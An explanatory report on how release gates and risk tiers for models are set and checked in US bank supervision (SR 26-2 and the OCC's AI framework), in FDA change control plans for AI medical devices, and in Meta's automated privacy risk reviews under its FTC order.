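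As an example of what can go wrong, Osterrieder cites the JPMorgan Chase trader nicknamed the London Whale, whose team lost the bank about $6 billion in 2012. According to Osterrieder, traders had changed the model that measured their possible losses so that it showed less risk.

A release gate can provide part of an effective challenge. Requiring the validator's signature before any release gives the validator influence, and the gate can check that the signer is not on the development team, but it cannot check whether the validator understood the model.

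SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but examiners used it to assess how well banks managed their models. According to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), it applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowances for each bank's size, complexity and extent of model use.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

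The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method or system, based on statistical, economic or financial theory, that turns data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory.

The guidance therefore counts a program that estimates a borrower's chance of default as a model, but not a Rego rule that blocks a release without a named approver. A bank could follow the guidance closely and never validate its own release gate. That would be unwise, because a faulty rule can let a bad model through.

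The agencies want banks to consider three things about each model:

| Factor | What it means | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | How easily the model could be wrong | Complexity, many or critical assumptions, poor or scarce data |
| Exposure | How much the output matters to the bank's business decisions | A large portfolio or a large effect on the business |
| Purpose | What the bank uses the model for | Meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk |

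Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, or how much it matters to the bank. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk in light of its materiality. A simple model that is material can therefore need closer attention than a complicated one that isn't. The agencies don't prescribe a formula, a number of tiers or dollar thresholds, so each bank has to set its own.

A bank may need only to list a model it deems immaterial, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models warrant more rigorous testing and validation. The timing of validation also depends on the model's method, how often it changes and what data the bank has.

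Validation usually comes before a model's first use, but the agencies allow exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need. In such cases, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people involved and choose suitable controls, such as a cap on its use. In a pipeline, the bank could record the early use as an exception that expires when the validation is due.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The $30 billion threshold reflects a bank's size rather than the importance of any model. A $20 billion bank that relies on one model for all its mortgages could be more vulnerable to an error in that model than a $200 billion bank that uses it for a small part of its lending.

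The guidance also says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner can't fault a bank merely for handling validation differently. But the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies cite existing regulations on the role of guidance for the statement about criticism, so it may be less of a break with the past than it sounds.

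### A car loan model and a marketing model

A hypothetical bank with $80 billion in assets uses one model to estimate the chance that a car loan applicant will default, and another to choose which customers get an email about a savings account.

| | Car loan model | Marketing model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Approving loans and setting aside money for losses | Choosing who gets an email |
| Exposure | $6 billion in loans | $2 million a year in advertising |
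| Inherent risk | Moderate: 30 inputs and a standard statistical method | High: 900 inputs and a neural network |
| Materiality | High | Low |
| Validation | Full validation before first use, every year and after major changes | Entry in the inventory and automated monitoring |

The marketing model is more complicated, but the car loan model is in the higher tier because its mistakes cost the bank more. Suppose the car loan model predicts that 2% of 20,000 new loans will default within a year, and 2.6% do. The bank then has 520 defaults instead of 400. If it loses $8,000 on each, its losses are $960,000 higher than it expected. If the marketing model overestimates the response to its emails by a similar proportion, the bank opens somewhat fewer savings accounts than it expected.

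Software could do much of the work of validating the car loan model. The agencies do not specify which steps a bank may automate, but a reasonable division would be:

| Part of validation | What software can do | What an independent person should judge |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Find missing values and shifts from earlier data | Whether the past borrowers resemble today's applicants |
| Conceptual soundness (whether the design makes sense) | Remove each input in turn and report how the scores change | Whether the assumptions are plausible and the inputs appropriate |
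| Outcomes analysis (comparing predictions with results) | Compare predicted and actual defaults for each type of loan | Why they differ, and whether to adjust or rebuild the model |
| Ongoing monitoring | Measure drift every month and alert the model's owner | Whether the model still suits its purpose |

The independent validator matters most when every check passes. Suppose the bank trained the car loan model on loans from 2022 to 2024, when US unemployment was low. The pipeline tests the model on loans held back from those years, then on loans from 2025, and it passes both tests. The validator could point out that none of this data covers a recession, when many borrowers lose their jobs at once. The bank might then test the model on loans from before the 2008 financial crisis, or limit how much it lends based on the model's predictions.

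Outcomes analysis is also slow. If the bank counts defaults over twelve months, it has to wait at least a year to compare its predictions with the results. In the meantime, software can detect some warning signs, such as applicants having lower incomes than those in the training data.

The marketing model's tier can change without anyone editing the model. If another department starts using its scores to set credit limits, a wrong score could cost the bank money or deny a customer credit. The agencies advise further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use, but a pipeline that runs only when the model's code or data change would not run in this case. The bank could add a check on the systems that read the scores and block any new connection until someone reassesses the model's materiality.

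### Letting the bank choose the tier

Flexibility is useful in practice because validators' time is limited. Suppose a bank has 400 models and a full validation takes one person six weeks. Validating every model each year would take 50 people, if each works 48 weeks. If only 80 models are material and the other 320 need two days each, 13 people are enough. If the bank doubled the time it spends on each material model, it would still need fewer than 25 people.

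A uniform rule would also ignore differences between banks. The agencies argue that a practice may work well at one bank but be inappropriate at another with a different risk profile or a different purpose for its model. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, applies similar reasoning to AI. In July 2026 she called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). A week later she said regulators should let banks decide how best to use new technology (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026).

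This approach is weak because the bank decides which of its own models are material, and a lower tier saves it time and money. It could understate the risk without lying. Suppose the bank counts a lending model as material only if it covers more than $2 billion in loans. If developers replace the $6 billion car loan model with six regional models of $1 billion each, none exceeds the threshold. But if all six rely on the same faulty income data, the error still affects all $6 billion in loans.

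The agencies also advise banks to assess model risk in aggregate, including the risk from shared data and assumptions. A gate that checks only one model's tier would not assess this aggregate risk. Portfolio size can understate a model's importance when a bank launches a new product, because the model covers no loans on the first day.

Harm to customers may also count for too little. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and judge exposure by how important a model's output is to the bank's decisions. Suppose the marketing model rarely picks older customers, and 10,000 of them leave $20,000 each in accounts that pay 0.5% because they never hear about the 4% account. Together they miss out on $7 million in interest a year. The bank saves that money, so the model would be rated harmless if risk were measured by the bank's own losses.

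A bank can reduce these problems by having independent validators, rather than developers, set the tiers. Software could also calculate each model's exposure from the loan records every night, add up the exposures of models that share data, and raise the tier when the total passes the threshold. Someone would still have to choose the threshold and decide whether customers' losses count towards it.

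An examiner who thinks a bank has set a tier too low can't criticise the bank just for departing from the guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, out of concern that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks. The request covers limits on examiners in general, not SR 26-2 in particular.

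### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers other machine learning, including the car loan model. For systems outside its scope, the agencies tell banks to choose controls based on their own risk management and governance practices.

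SR 26-2 can apply to only some of the models used in a loan decision. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes an income figure to the car loan model, the guidance covers the car loan model but not the language model. A validator would still have good reason to check the income figures, because poor inputs raise the car loan model's inherent risk. If a chatbot gave customers credit advice directly, as in Paul and Nandy's study, SR 26-2 would not apply to the chatbot, although the EU AI Act treats that system as high-risk.

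Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face these risks without definitive guidance. Harker (2026) is more optimistic about supervision, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC (2021) had already asked for comments on how financial institutions used and controlled AI, but that was before language models became common in business. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that regulators now ask banks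 about AI as part of routine examinations.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that fills some of the gap, applying mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It calls AI "super intelligence", as NIST's new draft does. The OCC suggests that banks could strengthen their controls as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase. It would classify a system's risk by those consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is.

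In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The definition in SR 26-2 would probably exclude both, the agent because it follows fixed rules and the drafting model because it is generative. A bank may also consider the effect on customers and whether the decision is reversible, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These factors would make it easier to take the older customers' $7 million into account.

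Like Paul and Nandy, the OCC distinguishes approval before each action from lighter oversight, in which a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster also describes approval "at meaningful lifecycle gates" and internal reports on exceptions to controls. A bank could build both into its pipeline.

The OCC allows banks to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to how quickly a system changes, how much its answers vary and whether an outside supplier keeps updating it. The yearly schedule for the car loan model would suit a language model badly if the supplier could replace the model a week after its validation. An automated test with a fixed set of questions could run every day, and a marked change in the answers could trigger an independent review.

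The framework is optional and creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. A bank doesn't have to define a separate risk appetite, or risk tolerance, for AI, but it must manage AI's contribution to its existing risks, such as bad loans or breaches of the law. The bank still decides how much of those risks to accept, and the examiner can ask how it reached that decision.

Rules for AI that banks buy from suppliers are also unsettled. In November the agencies gave the public more time to comment on proposed guidance about third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

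State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group issued questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. This material may matter most at small banks, for which SR 26-2 is generally less relevant. Six weeks before the OCC published its framework, Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) that the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

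## Medical devices: model updates approved in advance

The maker of an AI medical device can agree on thresholds with a regulator before it runs the tests, whereas a US bank chooses the thresholds for its own models and an examiner may ask about them afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices such as scan-reading software before they go on sale. The maker normally has to apply again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

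A device maker could retrain an AI model every month, but submitting a new application to FDA each time would delay improvements. In 2019 FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan to avoid this delay. The maker lists future changes, and the tests they must pass, in its application for the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

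FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) details what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the August 2025 version keeps the same three parts. FDA's priorities for 2026 also include final guidance on plans for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the maker plans and the performance it expects afterwards. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on data from more patients or accepting images from a new scanner. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

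In the modification protocol, the maker describes how it will carry out each change. The protocol covers collecting data, keeping the test set away from the developers, retraining, testing against limits fixed in advance, and releasing the update. It also covers telling users about the change and monitoring the device afterwards.

The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others. For example, one change might make a model flag more scans, and another might let it read blurrier images. Each might be safe alone, but together they could produce more false alarms than doctors can handle.

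FDA weighs the benefits and risks of each device and change rather than sorting plans into fixed risk tiers, so it may accept a change for one device and refuse the same change for another. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software helps a primary care provider examine images of skin lesions. The plan lets the maker extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. A version for patients to use themselves would need a new application because it brings risks the plan doesn't address.

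### Retraining a feeding tube checker

Another of FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays of hospital patients. If a feeding tube seems to be in the wrong place, the software flags the X-ray so a radiologist can read it sooner. The maker wants to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes. FDA leaves the figures blank, so the ones here are invented.

The test set has 1,200 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these X-rays, 200 show a misplaced tube and 1,000 show a correctly placed one. Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the software flags, and specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it does not flag. The plan has a separate limit for portable X-ray machines, which imaged 50 of the misplaced tubes.

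| Measure | Limit in the plan | Original version | Retrained version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 90% | 88% (176 of 200) | 93% (186 of 200) | Pass |
| Specificity | At least 88% | 90% (900 of 1,000) | 87% (870 of 1,000) | Fail |
| Sensitivity, portable machines | At least 80% | 84% (42 of 50) | 90% (45 of 50) | Pass |

The retrained version finds 10 more misplaced tubes but raises 30 more false alarms. Many doctors might accept that trade, because a misplaced tube can send liquid food into a patient's lungs. But the update missed one limit, so the maker can't release it under the plan. FDA expects the plan to state that the maker will record such a failure and not implement the change.

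The maker may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted image files. Otherwise it can keep selling the original version, or submit the retrained version to FDA and argue that its benefits outweigh the extra false alarms.

A device maker can't sign an exception for a model that has failed a check, as a manager at the hiring company could. Releasing the update anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

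The maker also has to keep to the agreed test. In FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the maker is forced to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) from the one in its plan. It would then need a new application, probably regardless of how well the new model scored.

### Who sets the limits, and who applies them

The maker proposes the limits, but FDA reviews them before anyone knows how the updates will score. Once the retrained model has scored 87%, the maker can't quietly lower the specificity limit to match, because a change to an authorised plan generally needs a new application.

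From then on, the maker checks each update against the limits itself. FDA doesn't approve each update before release, and it doesn't intend to re-examine those updates when the maker next applies for something else. This saves time for both sides, but if FDA accepts a limit that is too low, every later update will be checked against that same low limit.

### A real update to a lung-scan model

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a plan for updating it. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when any of these is missing.

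*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The criteria were sensitivity above 30%, specificity above 80%, and a drop of no more than ten percentage points in either from the first version.

The new version passed. It identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and false alarms among the other 217 fell from 29 to 26. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but passing only required evidence that the new version wasn't much worse.

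The 30% limit was stricter than its ten-point margin suggests. Ten points amounts to eight of the 83 patients, but the maker had to show that a score above the limit wasn't luck. At the usual 5% significance level, that takes at least 33 correct diagnoses out of 83, only one fewer than the old version made.

The results are less reassuring for patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, because both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease. A check for whether the new version is worse than the old one would pass the update for this subgroup, even though the software misses most cases.

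The test set may not represent today's patients either. About 86% of its 300 patients were White, all came from two US centres, and their records were from studies that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018. FDA recommends that makers add to or replace old test data so that the results reflect current patients and care.

These 300 patients were also the test set for the first version. Reusing them makes the comparison more precise, because both versions are tested on the same cases. But as with the chatbot's 200 attacks, a maker could end up tuning its updates to the test, and FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

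Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured a related problem that arises when developers use the same data to choose the best of several updates and to judge it. In 12 clinical tasks, a fifth of the updates accepted this way were false improvements, meaning they did no better than the old model on fresh data. Across all five collections of tasks, 38% to 64% of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to gain more than two points.

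BRIDGE is a gate that uses one part of the data to choose an update and another to test it. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. None of the updates it accepted in the clinical tasks was a false improvement, though those tasks came from only six sources. Fibresolve's second version would probably fail such a gate, because the confidence intervals for both of its gains include zero. A regulator therefore has to decide whether an update must be better or just not much worse.

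### Few plans and little public detail

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so the researchers concluded that some unidentified barrier was keeping other makers from doing so.

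Dabek and colleagues also found that a list of changes was reported for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%.

As with model cards, a section on the plan may contain little. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the public documentation of 34 radiology devices with plans against eight points drawn from FDA's guidance. The scores ranged from zero to eight, with a mean of five. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would lead the maker to retrain the model. For nine of the 34 devices, FDA's database didn't match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

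The full plans may contain these details, since FDA lets makers keep trade secrets out of public documents. But a hospital choosing between two devices can't compare limits that aren't public. FDA already recommends that makers publish a summary of the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each update must reach. The radiology review proposes making standardised reporting a condition of authorisation.

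### Decline over many small updates

An update can pass its tests and still make a device slightly worse, and these losses can add up over many updates. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines how it could affect AI devices. The paper defines an update as acceptable if no measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves.

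Suppose the margin is two points, and a model starts with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The first update lowers sensitivity to 88% and raises specificity to 91%. The next raises sensitivity to 89% and lowers specificity to 89%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by a point. If this pattern continued, both would be at 80% after 20 updates.

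A comparison with the original model would block the second update, since neither measure is above 90%. But if the model had meanwhile improved to 95% on both measures, comparing only with the original would allow an update that lowered them to 88% and 91%.

FDA recommends testing each update against both the original and the latest version. If a company seeks clearance for a new device because it is equivalent to an existing product, US law requires the company to compare it with the version of that product that FDA reviewed, not a version the maker has since updated under a plan.

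In Feng and colleagues' simulations, bio-creep was common under rules that used only one of the two comparisons, partly because any test sometimes passes a bad update by luck and a maker can propose many updates. Feng and colleagues also designed policies that limit the expected number of bad approvals over the whole series of updates. These policies controlled bio-creep while still approving most of the useful updates. The simulations assumed that the patient population and data source stayed the same, which is unlikely over several years in a hospital.

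In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built an automated gate that checks a new version of a model against both a fixed minimum and the original model. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original model had a sensitivity of 72.3%. A new version needed clinical review if its sensitivity was below 66% or more than 1.5 points below the original's.

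One retrained version scored 70.2%, well above the minimum, but the gate sent it for review because it had lost 2.1 points. The next version scored 69.7% and was approved, so the gate didn't catch every loss of this size. Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative and the system as a proof of concept.

### Monitoring devices in use

A fixed test set can't reveal that a hospital's patients or equipment have changed. Afdideh and colleagues point out that FDA collects reports of harm involving medical devices, but a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event. They tested a drift check on patient data from two hospitals. At the chosen threshold, it raised no false alarms for patients from the original hospital, and in batches of 500 or more it always detected that patients came from the other hospital. But the check uses only the model's inputs, so it would miss a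 new treatment that changed which patients developed sepsis without changing their data on arrival.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI to monitor AI tools in everyday use. It gathers the tools' results from participating sites, compares them with radiologists' reports and lets each site compare itself with the others. If the feeding tube software began to disagree with radiologists at only one hospital, that hospital could look for a local cause, such as a new X-ray machine. If disagreement rose at every site in the week after an update, the maker would have good reason to restore the previous version. FDA asks makers whether their plans include criteria for doing so.

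A registry like this records whether radiologists agree with the software, which is easier to collect than whether the software was right. A radiologist who has seen the software's flag may be swayed by it, and both can miss the same tube. The registry also gets no warning signs from sites that never join, which may include small hospitals whose patients differ most from the test set.

Neither a test set nor a registry of this kind shows whether patients are better off. HealthDay (2026) reports that a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 linked only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials. A plan can hold a device to the accuracy it had when FDA authorised it, but for most devices the study found no registered prospective trial that could test whether that accuracy benefits patients.

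### Changes nobody planned for

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed introducing similar plans for medical devices in the EU. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) support the idea in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, but doubt it will help the most innovative products, because makers often can't foresee what changes those products will need. A plan is also a poor fit for a system that keeps learning from new patients, or for an AI agent that consults a medical research database that other people keep updating.

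The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software retrains and updates a device automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not allow a device to learn on its own, or a maker to replace the model, without restriction.

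Generative AI is harder to evaluate because a written answer to a patient's question can be partly right, or right but dangerously worded, whereas a feeding tube is either in the right place or not. Makers may use a second language model to judge such answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for these judges, and proposes that when a judge has selected an update, the maker should also document an independent clinical evaluation. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA suggested that makers could rerun benchmarks after a change, and asked how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another.

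## Meta: automating most product risk reviews

A settlement with a US agency requires Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to review its product changes. In 2025 Meta began moving most of these reviews from people to software. Meta writes the review questions and decides what counts as a pass, whereas the FDA examines a device maker's limits before the maker can release updates under them.

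Until then, reviewers had to approve a new feature before it could go out to billions of users. They asked whether it could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR based on internal documents. Meta had a few hundred staff working mainly on privacy in late 2019 and more than 3,000 in late 2023, according to an older version of its *Privacy progress update*, though not all of them reviewed products.

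### What the FTC order requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first reached a privacy settlement with Facebook in 2012. In 2019 the US government accused the company of breaking it, partly by misrepresenting how much control users had over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms, without admitting or denying the allegations. The new terms are in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

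Under the order, Meta must carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that uses people's information. It must assess the risks, the safeguards, and whether it gives users enough notice and, where necessary, gets their consent. It must also record whether it approved the change, approved it with conditions, or rejected it.

A change that presents a material risk also needs a written Privacy Review Statement. The order's examples include completely new products, products directed to minors, and anything involving health, financial or biometric information. In the statement, Meta must list any known safeguard it chose not to use and explain why. This is close to a record of risk acceptance, but the order doesn't limit how much risk Meta may accept.

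The order doesn't require a person to do the review. The drafters could have required manual work, since a clause on outside app developers calls for "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans", but perhaps in 2020 they didn't imagine software doing the review. The order also requires Meta to adjust its privacy programme when more efficient technology becomes available. Automation therefore seems compatible with the text, as long as the automated process really assesses the risks. Reviews for violent content or falsehoods are outside the order unless they also concern personal information.

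Every quarter, Meta must give all its Privacy Review Statements and a list of all its privacy decisions to an independent assessor, whom the FTC can approve or refuse. Every two years, the assessor must report on gaps in the privacy programme without relying mainly on what Meta's managers say. The chief executive certifies each quarter that the programme complies, but he may rely on summaries and on his staff's certifications.

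The human process also had faults. The consulting firm Protiviti assessed the programme's first six months, up to April 2021, and concluded that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. In a legal response to the FTC, Meta (2024) quoted a more favourable passage, in which the assessor called the programme "appropriately comprehensive". Both descriptions could be fair, since the programme was only six months old.

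Neither gives an error rate for the reviewers. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* quotes a passage of the public copy that blacks out even the number of documents the assessor examined. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the software is worse than the people it replaced.

### The questionnaire and the instant decision

Allyn and Bond describe the new process from an internal slide. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements.

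People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants more feedback, but no longer by default. The documents put the automated share at up to 90% of risk assessments. The current version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 reviews a month, so 90% would be 1,620 automated assessments, with 180 left for people.

EMARKETER, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay a launch. In the European Union, decisions and oversight were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

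Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further, telling IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the rules don't cover goes to a person.

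The internal documents showed that Meta was considering automation in AI safety, youth risk and the spread of violent or false content. Sherman confirmed part of this by listing AI governance and youth protection among the first areas for the new process. This doesn't contradict Meta's statement about low-risk decisions, because sensitive areas also include low-risk decisions, such as changing the colour of a button in a teenager's account. But it matters a lot how Meta separates these changes from riskier ones.

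Current and former employees doubted that product teams could make that separation. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, also objected, and *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) argued that AI is unsuited to the task.

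Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it. Surveys of ordinary software teams also give some reason not to assume that automating the reviews will cause harm, since they found no evidence that outside approval reduced failures. But those surveys measured faulty releases, so they would miss the harm from a feature that works as designed but exposes teenagers to strangers.

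### Rules, suggestions and decisions

Part of the disagreement comes from using "AI" for three different things.

| Kind of automation | What happens | Example at Meta | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Software applies a condition that people wrote | Blocking the use of data for a purpose Meta has not allowed | The rule is wrong, or nobody wrote one |
| AI suggestion | A model proposes something and a person decides | Filling in review forms, pointing out likely requirements | The person accepts a bad suggestion |
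| AI decision | The model's judgement stands unless someone later overturns it | An instant decision, if a model interprets the answers and no expert checks the result | The product launches before anyone notices |

Meta has all the parts needed to enforce fixed rules. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy controls that act at the point where a program accesses data. These controls work regardless of what the product team wrote in its questionnaire, so they are a much stronger safeguard than a promise from the team.

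In Sherman's example, too, a new product could go through fixed, human-written rules on deleting data before a person did the final review. If every instant decision worked this way, his statement that AI makes no risk decisions would be accurate.

But a process can combine human-written rules with a model's judgement. People might write an excellent rule for products that teenagers use, and a language model might then classify a product as outside that rule, based on the team's description. Sherman's remarks, as IAPP reported them, don't make clear which steps Meta gives to a model.

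A later statement by Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), is no clearer on this point. It says that in most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts double-check for accuracy. It doesn't say whether experts check every result before launch, which would make the AI's output a suggestion, or only a sample, which would leave the AI to decide the rest. Protti also wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", and Meta had told NPR that people did not assess some projects, so at least some products probably launch without an expert's check.

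### Job cuts, audits and a dispute over the order

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that more than 100 employees lost their jobs, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. According to Futurism's *Risky Business*, Protti wrote in a memo to staff that standardisation let technology handle many routine decisions. He also claimed "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

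That claim may be true, since fixed rules are more consistent than human reviewers. But when Protti again described the results as dramatically better in 2026, he gave no error rates or audit results to support this. The cuts could also have left fewer experts for the audits and the remaining manual reviews, or the experts may have had time to spare once the routine work was gone.

The assessor should eventually provide better evidence. The first assessment covered the six months to April 2021, and each later one covers two years. On that schedule, the period covering most of the automated process so far runs from April 2025 to April 2027, and the report is due within 60 days of its end. The order requires the assessor to evaluate any safeguard Meta revises during the period. The public may see little of the report if it is redacted as heavily as in 2021.

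Meta and the FTC disagree about who can change the order. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the gaps the assessor found posed substantial risks to the public, and it proposed new terms. One would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the whole privacy programme had no material gaps. According to *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), this would have made the assessor "the master of all new launches".

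The proposal amounts to a fail-closed gate controlled by an outsider. It would not have scaled with risk, because one material gap anywhere in the programme could have blocked a new emoji as well as a new use of children's data. But it would have taken the launch decision away from Meta, which profits from launching and has kept that decision under both the old reviews and the new ones.

Meta argued that only a federal court could revise the settlement. A district judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction, but an appeals court reversed him in May 2025 and told him to consider Meta's arguments, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) considered whether the FTC's order was part of the district court's order. The parties were still arguing in November 2026, when Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the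 judge's court had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

Meta also faced two very expensive legal defeats in 2026, but neither is evidence about the automated reviews. In August it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its platforms had harmed and addicted children (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had lied 26 times on subjects including data privacy and hate speech (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*), and a judge then ordered it to pay $25 billion (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The New Mexico case was about what Meta told the public, not how it reviewed its products.

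### When the questionnaire sets the tier

The new process could fail for a hypothetical photo app feature that suggests nearby people to follow. On the questionnaire, the team answers that the feature collects no new data, because the app already records where people take photos. They also answer that it isn't directed to minors, because it is for everyone.

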